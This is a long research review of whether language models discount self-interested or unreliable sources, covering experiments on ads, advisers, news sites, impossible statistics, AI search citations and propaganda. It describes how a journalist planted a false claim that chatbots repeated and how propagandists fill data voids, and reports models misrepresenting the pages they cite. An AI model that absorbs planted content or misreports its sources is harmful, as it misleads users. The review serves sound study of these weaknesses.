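A language model can agree with people and still discount too little, since human readers often correct too little for a stake. Three of the four large language models without built-in reasoning agreed with people slightly more closely than the rational model did when it used those models' own ratings. Wu and colleagues suggest that the language models may share some human shortcuts or biases that the rational model leaves out.

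### Real advertisements

In their third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 random sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, in which the video's maker is paid to recommend a product. They used GPT-4o to replace brand and product names with general descriptions, so that the models being tested could not rely on what they already knew about a product. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B then rated the product, how good the deal was for the channel, and how much the channel cared about its viewers.

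Correlations with the rational model fell from between 0.85 and 0.91 to between −0.01 and 0.19. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt asking the language model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives for recommending the product. This raised the correlation in all twelve combinations of language model and prompt, significantly in eight, but the highest was 0.31. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that it accounts for, so a language model's views about the channel's motives accounted for at most about a tenth of the variation in its product ratings. The corresponding share for GPT-4o in the credit-card experiment was about 83%.

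Message length seems to be part of the problem. Even with the extra sentence, GPT-4o's correlation in one set-up was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the messages and zero for the longest quarter. The shorter messages had the higher correlation in ten of the twelve combinations, and in the other two both correlations were zero. Wu and colleagues conclude that the additional detail in longer messages distracts models from the speaker's motives.

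The fall probably exaggerates how much vigilance the language models lost. All of these channels had sponsors, so their stakes differed much less than a $0 bonus differs from a $1,000 one. A factor that barely varies can't explain much of the variation in a reader's judgments, even if the reader discounts every advertisement correctly. The messages also described what the products did. A good reader would use that information, but the rational model includes only the speaker's motives, so using it would lower the correlation with that model. Wu and colleagues raise a related possibility, that the language models were responding to signs of the speaker's competence.

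Some of the loss must still have come from inattention, because the extra sentence in the prompt raised the correlations without changing the advertisements. The models could take the sponsor's payment into account, but often did so only when the prompt reminded them. The higher correlations don't show that the reminder made their product ratings more accurate.

### Sponsored products and dishonest experts

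*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how models choose between offers, rather than how they rate them. In a mock online shop, a model had to buy one of eight similar products, such as staplers or fitness watches. The researchers randomly assigned "Sponsored" labels, page positions, prices and ratings to isolate the effect of each on the model's choice.

In one shopping experiment, all three models tested were less likely to buy a product with a sponsored label. When the shop presented the products as a text list, the label reduced the chance of choosing a product from a baseline of 10% to 8.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.8% for GPT-4.1. The models responded to a declared payment even though the prompt didn't ask them to think about motives.

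These discounts can't all be calibrated, since the same label removed about a tenth of one model's purchases and four-fifths of another's. It is also unclear why the label should count against a product at all. Sellers of unlabelled products want to make a sale too, and the label only shows that one seller paid for a prominent place. A reader should therefore stop treating that place as a recommendation, which would return the product to its baseline. Discounting the product further would require a reason to think that worse products advertise more, and there was none in the experiment. GPT-4.1 may simply have learned to dislike advertisements. The same models were more likely to buy products that the shop had labelled "Overall Pick", although a shop may also have a stake in what customers buy.

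*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied a market where the seller is also the expert, as when a mechanic diagnoses a fault and charges for the repair. Language models played both the experts and their customers. When no rule protected customers, they approached an expert only in a version that prompted the models to value efficiency. When a liability rule prevented experts from providing too little treatment, all the customers took part.

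Staying away was often sensible, because the unregulated experts charged so much that customers could expect to lose money. The customers were worse at working out which experts had a reason to cheat. In the standard economic theory of such markets, a customer who can see which repair was done should compare the expert's profit on each kind. A mechanic who earns more from replacing an engine than from fixing a hose has a reason to recommend a new engine, while one who earns the same from both does not. The model customers didn't make this comparison, and seem to have distrusted experts in general instead of using prices to judge how much to discount each one's advice.

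Nobody appears to have repeated the physicians' experiment on language models by giving them clinical trial reports that differ only in who funded the trial. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) included a conflict-of-interest disclosure among the features it varied in simulated workplace conversations, but its main results concern fabricated statistics. So we don't know whether an AI reader that avoids a sponsored product would also discount a sponsored drug trial.

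### Do reasoning models do worse?

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, usually outperform other models on mathematics and programming. But when Wu and colleagues tested models for vigilance, all three reasoning models were less consistent than the four large models without built-in reasoning.

The averages combine two versions of the task, and the reasoning models did worse in one of them. In the first version, the adviser spoke to the model as though it were the customer, and the reasoning models' correlations were between 0.76 and 0.79, about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash's. In the second, a user described the recommendation and asked for the model's opinion. In that version, o1's correlation fell to 0.65, o3-mini's fell to 0.67, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.79 to −0.14. The large models without built-in reasoning scored about the same in both versions.

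These reasoning models could discount a self-interested adviser, but did so less consistently when helping someone else. This is a serious weakness, since most AI readers work for a user. Wu and colleagues don't identify its cause. Writing out the reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to cause it, because chain-of-thought prompting made no significant difference to the other models in this experiment.

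The test may also have put reasoning models at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues limited their output to 750 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), though such models often use thousands on a hard problem. If the limit cut off their reasoning, their scores would understate what they could do. Because of the cost, the researchers also ran each reasoning model only ten times per condition, compared with 40 times for most others, so chance affected their results more.

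All three reasoning models date from late 2024 or early 2025, and no one seems to have published a replication on models from 2026. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) adapted the three experiments to language teaching in *Beyond Skepticism*, but they used models from the same period as the original, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that prompting models to consider a teacher's aims greatly improved the results. Their paper deserves little weight, partly because it supports its model of teaching with citations on unrelated subjects such as the structure of computer networks.

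The best recent comparison comes from a different task, bargaining. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), models bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The seller knew the buyer's maximum price, but the buyer knew only a range for the seller's minimum. In one exchange, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice called $1.95 a fair price. Another model, GPT-5.2, read the conversations and scored how readily buyers accepted claims they couldn't check, from 0 (complete distrust) to 4 (complete trust).

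| Buyer | Type | Credulity score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Reasoning | 2.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No extended reasoning | 2.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | Reasoning | 2.31 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Reasoning | 2.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No extended reasoning | 2.58 |

A score of 2 meant that the buyer evaluated claims critically, and a score of 3 meant that it tended to trust them without pushing back. Reasoning models were no more credulous than the others. But every seller wanted a higher price, so the study can't show how the buyers' trust would vary with the size of the seller's stake.

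The buyers also bargained harder than their trusting messages suggested. They ended up with between 58% and 70% of the money at stake, although economic theory predicts that the better-informed seller should do better. Players who didn't know the other side's limit usually opened with an offer beyond it and held out for a good price, whatever the other side told them. A model can therefore sound as if it believes a seller without basing its offers on the seller's claims.

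### Skill does not bring vigilance

Being good at a task might make models more vigilant, even if better reasoning doesn't. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

One model played a puzzle while another, which had the correct solution, gave it advice. The adviser was instructed either to help the player or to make it fail. In the first two conditions, the player was told only that the advice might or might not be useful. In a third, where the advice was always bad, the player was also told that the adviser might be trying to mislead it. Five models each took both roles on ten puzzles.

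The researchers scored vigilance from −1 to 1. They counted the games in which a player resisted bad advice or benefited from good advice, and subtracted those in which bad advice misled the player or good advice failed to help. They then divided the result by the number of games in which the advice could have made a visible difference.

| Player | Puzzles solved alone | Vigilance without a warning | Vigilance with a warning |
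|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | −0.07 | −0.06 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast solved almost every puzzle alone, but GPT-5 was the most vigilant of the five models and Grok the least. Skill did not significantly predict vigilance across the models, though five are too few to rule out a relationship. Grok's results still show that a bad adviser can ruin the performance of a model that is very good at the task.

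GPT-5 needed no help with any puzzle, so it would have scored a perfect 1 by ignoring every adviser, good or bad. Its high score therefore shows that it resisted bad advice, but not that it could tell bad advice from good. Grok could have done almost as well by ignoring every adviser, so it relied on advice it didn't need.

This experiment did not test whether models discount a source whose stake they know. The players never learned what an adviser had to gain, and even the warning was only that the adviser might mean harm. They also didn't have to rely on the adviser's word alone, because they could check each suggestion against the board. That makes Grok's failure more worrying, since an AI reader can seldom check a manufacturer's claim so easily.

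The warning helped Gemini most. Once warned, Gemini solved about as many puzzles with a hostile adviser as it did alone, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly improved. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found a similar weakness in much smaller reasoning models. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions with four options and told the models how often its source was right. A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its hint should have no effect, and a hint from a source that is never right should make the models less likely to choose the suggested answer. Both kinds of hint made them more likely to choose it, and so, to a small extent, did a hint from someone the prompt described as malicious. The prompts described the source's reliability or ill will but, again, no stake in the answer.

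The Sokoban players also generally wrote more tokens before each move when they solved a puzzle despite bad advice than when they solved it alone, and fewer when bad advice made them fail a puzzle they could otherwise solve. One explanation is that the misled players adopted the adviser's plan instead of working out their own.

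## Why do models fail to use what they know about a source?

A reader who gives a source too much weight may have misjudged it, or may have judged it correctly and then ignored that judgement. A shopper who mistakes a filter company for a testing laboratory makes the first error. A shopper who knows the company sells filters but still repeats its 99% figure to a friend as fact makes the second. The first shopper needs better information about the source, which the second already has.

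Researchers have separated these two failures in language models mainly by varying how reliable a source is in general. Only one of the experiments below also varied something like a stake, and its result is hard to interpret.

### Measuring both failures

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in about 670,000 trials. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. Then they told it what number a particular news site had given and asked for its answer again. The site's number was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, which the researchers measured with a composite of several existing ratings.

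A model that used reliability would change its answer more when a reliable site contradicted it. But the correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was only 0.03 overall, and no model exceeded 0.06. These correlations are noisy because they mix questions with different units. When changes were compared for the same question and the same claim, the more reliable site still produced the larger change in only 51% or 52% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The models responded slightly more to a site's popularity, with a correlation of 0.07.

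To find out why, the researchers had the models rate each site's reliability before answering, and told them to change their answers more for more reliable sites. The ratings correlated with the composite scores at 0.41, so the models knew something about the sites but misjudged many of them. The changes in their answers correlated at only 0.089 with the composite scores and at 0.46 with the models' own ratings, so the models followed their ratings only loosely, even when told to follow them.

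The 0.46 may even overstate the link between the rating and the change. The models saw the claim before they rated the site, so an absurd number could have lowered both without one affecting the other.

Ignoring the source was sometimes reasonable. The models kept their first answer in 48% of trials, and more than half of those answers were right. A model that already has the right answer has little need to consider which site disagrees. But in another 30% of trials, the models moved away from the truth, sometimes abandoning a correct answer, and judging the source better could have helped.

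Newer and larger models were not consistently better at using a source's reliability. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, and it was better at moving towards claims closer to the truth. Yet its responses correlated with reliability only about half as strongly as GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 responded to reliability more than their "mini" versions did, but GPT-5 did not. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model check a claim against what it knows, whereas judging a source requires knowledge about that source.

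Asking for a rating first roughly tripled the correlation with reliability, though from a very low base. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating also raised the correlation, but made the models too willing to give up correct answers. Asking them whether their first answer had been correct helped them keep correct answers. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a similarly small benefit from having a model assess documents before using them. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, gpt-oss-20b's score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

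### When the source's record is in the prompt

A model can't use a source's reliability well if it has no information about the source. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) removed this difficulty by putting each source's record in the prompt. Two observers disagreed about a fact, such as where something was, and one had been right more often in the past. The researchers asked a model which observer had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which report it supported. Then they swapped the two records. A model that relied on the records should then have supported the other report.

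| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of the swap on its choices (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |

All six models could identify the observer with the better record, so misjudgement can't explain these differences. Qwen3.8-27B made no use of this judgement, while GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time. Therefore, not all language models fail to act on a correct judgement.

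A model that responds strongly to the record can still be a poor reader in other ways. GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether the reports rested on independent evidence, but GPT-6 Sol's shifted by less than one. Some models also responded to irrelevant details. Reordering the text shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, whereas swapping the records shifted them by less than one.

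Zhang and colleagues also changed how much weight two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models gave to the record without supplying new evidence. Restating the facts increased the effect of the swap. Adding a rule about how to weigh evidence increased it by 39 and 47 points over a version that only presented the evidence in a structured record. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no comparable response.

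### Impossible statistics in a group conversation

Sometimes the reason to doubt a source is in the claim itself. Pradhan and Goley had six models read a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed and estimate the true figure. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know what share of its customers a company keeps. An analyst describes a study of 2,400 accounts and puts the share at 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78% or 74.97% to 75.03%, depending on the version of the thread.

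The second interval is impossible with only 2,400 accounts. The margin of error for a sample that size is about 1.7 percentage points either way, and a margin of 0.03 points would require about eight million accounts. A marketing scenario used a p-value lower than its experiment could produce, and a public health scenario used a correlation higher than the measurements allowed.

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's pull with what they call the Source Preference Index:

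index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

The index is 0 if the model's estimate matches the average of the other figures and 1 if it matches the analyst's. In one thread, the other figures were 48% and 80%, which average 64%, and the analyst's was 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated 74%, so the index was (74 − 64)/(75 − 64), or 0.91. In its reasoning, the model called the analyst's interval impossibly narrow but still treated the 75% as credible.

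When nobody in the thread agreed with the analyst, adding valid statistics to a description of the method increased the analyst's influence. Adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much, though they should not have increased it at all and arguably should have reduced it.

The 74% combines both kinds of failure. When the researchers showed the models the analyst's claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of cases, but none identified the impossible p-value in more than 23%. In the marketing scenario, they mostly didn't recognise the flaw.

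The table below shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, by scenario, for two of the models. The shares are averaged over threads with different amounts of agreement. Equal weighting would give the analyst 25%.

| Scenario and model | Found the flaw when shown the claim alone | Share with no statistics | Share with valid statistics | Share with impossible statistics |
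|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Customer retention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Public health, Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Public health, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Marketing, Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Marketing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 77% | 87% | 88% |

In the retention scenario, these models gave the analyst no extra credit for the impossible interval. They still reacted too little, since an analyst who reports an impossible interval deserves less trust than one who reports none. The public health scenario is the clearest case of unused knowledge. Both models almost always found the flaw when they reviewed the claim alone, yet in the thread the analyst had more influence with the impossible correlation than with a valid correlation.

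The review was an easier test than the thread, because the models were told to look for problems. They reported problems in every claim, including the valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. In the threads, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the impossible retention interval in only 12% to 29% of cases. When they questioned it, they still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time.

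The researchers also used probes on two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect whether it contains a particular piece of information. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so it couldn't succeed by memorising the wording. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe for whether the analyst's method suited the problem scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe for whether the numbers were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56.

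While reading the thread, the models carried a general signal about the method but almost none about the validity of the numbers. When they read the claim alone, the probe for the numbers scored 0.87 and 0.88. Those scores are inflated because they count a probe as successful even if it was consistently wrong, as it was in several tests of the public health scenario.

### A checklist that names the flaw

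Pradhan and Goley then tried telling the models what to look for. Their most specific prompt told models to check whether each interval and p-value fitted the sample size, whether any correlation was too high for the type of data, and whether the method suited the study. It also told them to give less weight to any source that failed. Nobody could write such a prompt in practice without anticipating the flaws. The next table gives the analyst's index with and without this prompt, again when nobody else agreed with the analyst.

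| Model | Impossible statistics, without checklist | Impossible statistics, with checklist | Valid statistics, without checklist | Valid statistics, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
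| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The checklist helped all six models tell good evidence from bad. The gap between their trust in valid statistics and their trust in impossible ones widened in every model, from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus, and GPT-5.4 lost very little trust in the valid figures. Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that the checklist produced blanket skepticism is therefore too harsh. They base it on the finding that every model that lowered its trust in impossible statistics also lowered its trust in valid ones.

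The downside was much larger for Opus and Sonnet, probably because of the habit they showed in the reviews, where they criticised every valid claim. A model told to look for statistical problems will also raise doubts about a sound interval, and then act on them. In signal detection terms, the checklist improved the models' sensitivity but also lowered these two models' threshold for withholding trust.

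A vaguer instruction to verify that each source's statistics were consistent produced something closer to blanket distrust. In every model except Opus, it lowered the index by nearly the same amount for valid and impossible statistics.

### The conflict-of-interest line

The same experiment varied whether a short line hinted at a conflict of interest for the analyst and two of the other sources. Some of these lines describe a real stake. In the marketing scenario, an advertising agency reports good results and has proposed doubling its fee because of them. Other lines are closer to credentials, such as the public health analyst's line that the same model predicted the spring surge two weeks before the state's surveillance detected it.

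The disclosures had very little effect. On average, a disclosure moved estimates towards the analyst by 0.018 on the index, or by 0.056 when nobody else agreed with the analyst. Replacing a bare claim with a described method and valid statistics moved estimates by 0.445.

Even the direction of the small effect is ambiguous, because Pradhan and Goley don't report whose disclosures produced the shift. A move towards the analyst would be a sensible discount if the bank or the agency had the conflict, but if the analyst had it, the move would give more weight to the conflicted source.

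The models seldom mentioned these conflicts. One of the researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen reasoning traces and marked only three as noting a conflict of interest. Yet half of the threads were designed to include a line hinting at a conflict for the analyst, and seven in eight included such a hint about at least one person. This suggests that the models mostly overlooked the hints or treated them as too minor to mention. Stating openly that the analyst would earn a commission might have worked better, since large models did respond to plainly stated payments in the credit-card experiment.

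### Institutions, followers and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, examined which sources a model prefers when it knows only what kind of source each one is. They gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, building or event, such as two nationalities for the same woman. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how the attribution changed the probability of each answer.

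Most of the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. This ranking reflects general credibility and ignores a source's stake in the conclusion, so a government agency would rank at the top even when it was defending its own record.

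The ranking was also easy to overturn. When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, the models came to prefer it to the government's, a shift of about 30 percentage points. When two different users each had their own table, the shift was 34 points. But when both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's version. The models were responding mainly to the repeated text and hardly to the number of people vouching for it. A model with this weakness would be more confident in the filter's 99% figure after reading fifty retailers' copies of it.

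Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference agreed with its behaviour and was significantly stronger. In another 38, the two conflicted. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually did not restore the original ranking. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so newer ones may do better.

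### What could explain the gap?

Long texts may distract models from what they know about a source. Models tracked a channel's motives less well in longer sponsorship messages. But length can't be the whole explanation, because models also failed on short texts. Pradhan and Goley's threads were under 500 tokens, and Ashkinaze and colleagues named the site and its claim in a single sentence.

A model can also notice a brief remark about authorship in a very long document. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) changed only the statement about AI use in 150 real conference papers and had six AI reviewers rate them. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work. Statements about help with writing or code made no significant difference. These results suggest that a model can use a striking fact about an author even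 in a long text but may not use a mild one, although the study did not test statements about an author's stake in the conclusion.

There is stronger evidence that the appearance of rigour sways models, at least where a source describes its methods. In Pradhan and Goley's threads, describing a suitable method made the analyst much more influential, whether or not the numbers were possible. Methods that didn't fit the problem added little, so technical language alone was not enough. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that models learn this from published text, where a sound description of a method usually accompanies consistent numbers, so little in the text teaches models to check them.

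Rigour can't explain the results for news sites, because the sites gave a number and no method. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models use popularity as a proxy for trustworthiness. The preference for large circulations and follower counts fits this. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) fits it too, having found that models, particularly large ones, strongly prefer some well-known news outlets, academic venues and shopping sites over others, and that these preferences are similar from one model to another. But popularity accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in how far the models changed their answers about news sites.

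Training to please people might also make models accept whatever they hear. If so, a model should defer less to a claim from its own search than to one from a user. Ashkinaze and colleagues reworded their prompt so that the claim came from the model's own search, and tested this on GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini. The models' response to reliability did not change. This result also counts against the idea that the models were sensibly ignoring hearsay.

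Pradhan and Goley compared versions of OLMo 3 from successive stages of training. The model's ability to distinguish valid from impossible statistics was already close to zero after it had learned from example answers, before it was trained on preferences between answers. Preference training didn't change that ability, and later training on problems with checkable answers improved it only slightly. A tendency to please users might still explain why models sometimes abandon correct answers, but it doesn't explain why they accept impossible statistics.

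More of these results fit a simpler explanation, that many models weigh a source only when the prompt makes this part of the task. For example, Pradhan and Goley's system prompt described the model's job as helping a team aggregate estimates. Asking for a reliability rating, stating a rule for weighing evidence and supplying a checklist all helped at least some models distinguish better between sources, without telling them anything new about those sources. However, prompts helped the news-site models only a little, partly because those models often misjudged the sites. GPT-6 Sol also followed the source with the better record every time without the extra rule.

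## What happens when companies and governments write for AI readers?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose what a model read. An assistant connected to a search engine finds its own documents, and companies and governments can publish pages hoping it will find them.

Suppose someone asks an assistant which water filters remove lead. The assistant writes one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a short list of results. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave shopping and booking agents up to ten results per query, each with a title, some text and a web address. The agents compared the results with the request, then selected some or searched again. After choosing results, a chatbot writes an answer in its own words, usually with links to its sources. The AI summaries above many search results, such as Google's AI Overviews,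 do much the same for people who only typed a search.

An author's stake can distort an AI's answer if the search engine returns mostly pages from interested parties, or if the model gives those pages too much weight. Outsiders usually see only the finished answer, because AI companies reveal little about what the search engine and the model each do.

Interested parties write most of the pages on many narrow questions because nobody else has a reason to. Thousands of people have written about whether to filter tap water, but perhaps only the manufacturer has published anything on how long a particular cartridge lasts. Researchers call a topic with little reliable information online a "data void". *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how propagandists from Russia, China and Iran plant falsehoods in these gaps, which chatbots then absorb.

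### A reporter's claim about himself

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain deliberately filled a data void, as he recounts in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. He published an article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and described a South Dakota championship he had made up. The article took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were confidently repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not.

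Hardly anyone searches for this topic, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out, so one page could easily dominate the results. Even so, the three systems that repeated the claim had good reason to be cautious, because the page praised its own author. Claude avoided the mistake, but its answer doesn't show how. It may have doubted the page or never found it.

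One invented claim isn't enough to measure how often assistants repeat what companies say about their own products. Larger studies have measured other things, mainly which pages assistants cite and how they handle political falsehoods.

Companies have a reason to write pages that AI search systems will use, and in 2024 Pranjal Aggarwal and five colleagues named this practice "generative engine optimization", by analogy with search engine optimization. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 paper as a sign that publishers have begun to adapt to AI search. The practice can be honest, as when a filter company states its test conditions clearly so that a model can find them.

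### Who wrote the pages that assistants cite?

Seo and colleagues put 11,200 real questions to ten search-connected models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The questions came from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers chose communities on topics such as medicine and personal finance, where good answers require expertise and companies have an incentive to shape opinion. They then examined 761,495 citations.

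Company pages made up 21.1% of the citations, blogs and social media 29.2%, official institutions 17.5%, and research 8.8%. Company pages' share was close to 21% for every model, but the balance between official sources and blogs varied widely. Since the researchers picked topics that interest companies, company pages probably make up a smaller share of citations for questions in general.

A company page can be the right source for a question. Someone who asks what an error code means, for example, may want the manufacturer's manual. The researchers also checked whether each page's purpose suited the question, and counted a promotional page cited for a factual question as a mismatch. Only 5.1% of all citations were mismatches. Even if all of those had been company pages, about three quarters of the company pages would have passed. But the researchers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini,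 to judge what each page was for. They didn't test whether an informative page left out unfavourable facts, as the filter company did when it published one test out of five.

In 27.1% of citations, the type of source was unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog cited for a medical answer. In 30.6%, the model misrepresented the page it cited. Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources in only 8.0% of citations but misrepresented its sources in 42.3%, while the figures for Claude Haiku were 30.1% and 12.3%. A user who wants to discount a claim for its author's stake needs to know who the author is and what the author actually wrote.

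Readers may not be able to tell from an AI's answer whether its sources had a stake in the conclusion. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, but Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

Differences between the companies that built the models accounted for 96% of the variation in how suitable the sources were. Seo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the companies' search systems. The comparison can't fully separate search from training, because it covers only five companies and each also trains its models differently. But a pair of Perplexity models supports the search explanation. The reasoning version misrepresented 18.0% of its sources, compared with 34.1% for the other version, while the share of unsuitable sources differed by less than two percentage points.

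Models also prefer results from some sites over others. Song and colleagues tested 12 models on requests for products, hotels and academic papers, using pairs of results in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When the worse result came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, models chose the worse result 68% of the time in the median case. When the sites were swapped, this fell to 2%. Most models favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. Both companies want to sell hotel rooms, so the models were favouring certain sources in general rather than discounting evidence from those with a stake.

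### Falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia

Governments have a stake in how people see their wars and their rivals. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the US public broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so one of the questions was why Ukraine had bombed it.

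In mid-July 2026, the researchers put these 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. The chatbots rebutted the falsehood about three quarters of the time on average. To count as a rebuttal, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. All six chatbots met this standard on the leading question about the monastery.

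The AI summaries above search results also rebutted most of the falsehoods, but less often than the chatbots did. Google's summaries usually succeeded, Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The result for Bing is based on few answers, since it produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions. NPR also counted how often each type of source left a falsehood completely unchallenged. Chatbots did this less often than the first page of ordinary search results, and AI summaries did it more often.

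These scores measure accuracy, not whether the chatbots took a government's stake into account. A chatbot that finds a fact-check can rebut a story without considering who benefits from it. Because every story was false, a chatbot could also have scored perfectly by rejecting everything from state media, even if it would reject true reports too. A few answers did mention the source. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

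NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded. These sources may have misled Claude, or they may have appeared more often on questions that were harder because few other pages covered the topic. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

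### Why other tests found more errors

In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported a much less favourable result. Its reporters had been asking three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about the claims they were checking since February, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, and Grok mistook a video of a fire in Saudi Arabia for one in Tel Aviv.

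NewsGuard's earlier audits also found many failures. In 2024, it tested ten chatbots on stories from a Russian network of 167 websites posing as local news outlets, and the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in a third of their responses. Its 2025 audits covered false claims in the news more broadly. NewsGuard (2025) gives the June results, and The Decoder gives the August results.

| Test | Systems | Result |
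|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2024 | 10 chatbots | One third of responses repeated the falsehood |
| NewsGuard, June 2025 | 11 chatbots | 28% repeated it, 12% gave no answer, 60% rebutted it |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 chatbots | 35% repeated it, none refused to answer |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 chatbots with web access | About 75% rebutted it |
| Full Fact, from February 2026 | 5 models through developer channels | 39 major errors, total number of answers not given |

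Timing probably explains much of the contrast between the two 2026 tests. Full Fact asked its questions just before it published its own article, when there might be no rebuttal for a model to find. NPR asked about stories that NewsGuard had already identified and researched, some of them more than six months old. When Full Fact repeated its questions after publication, all the models that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected their answers. Other errors remained. For example, two Gemini models still accepted a fake photograph of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission.

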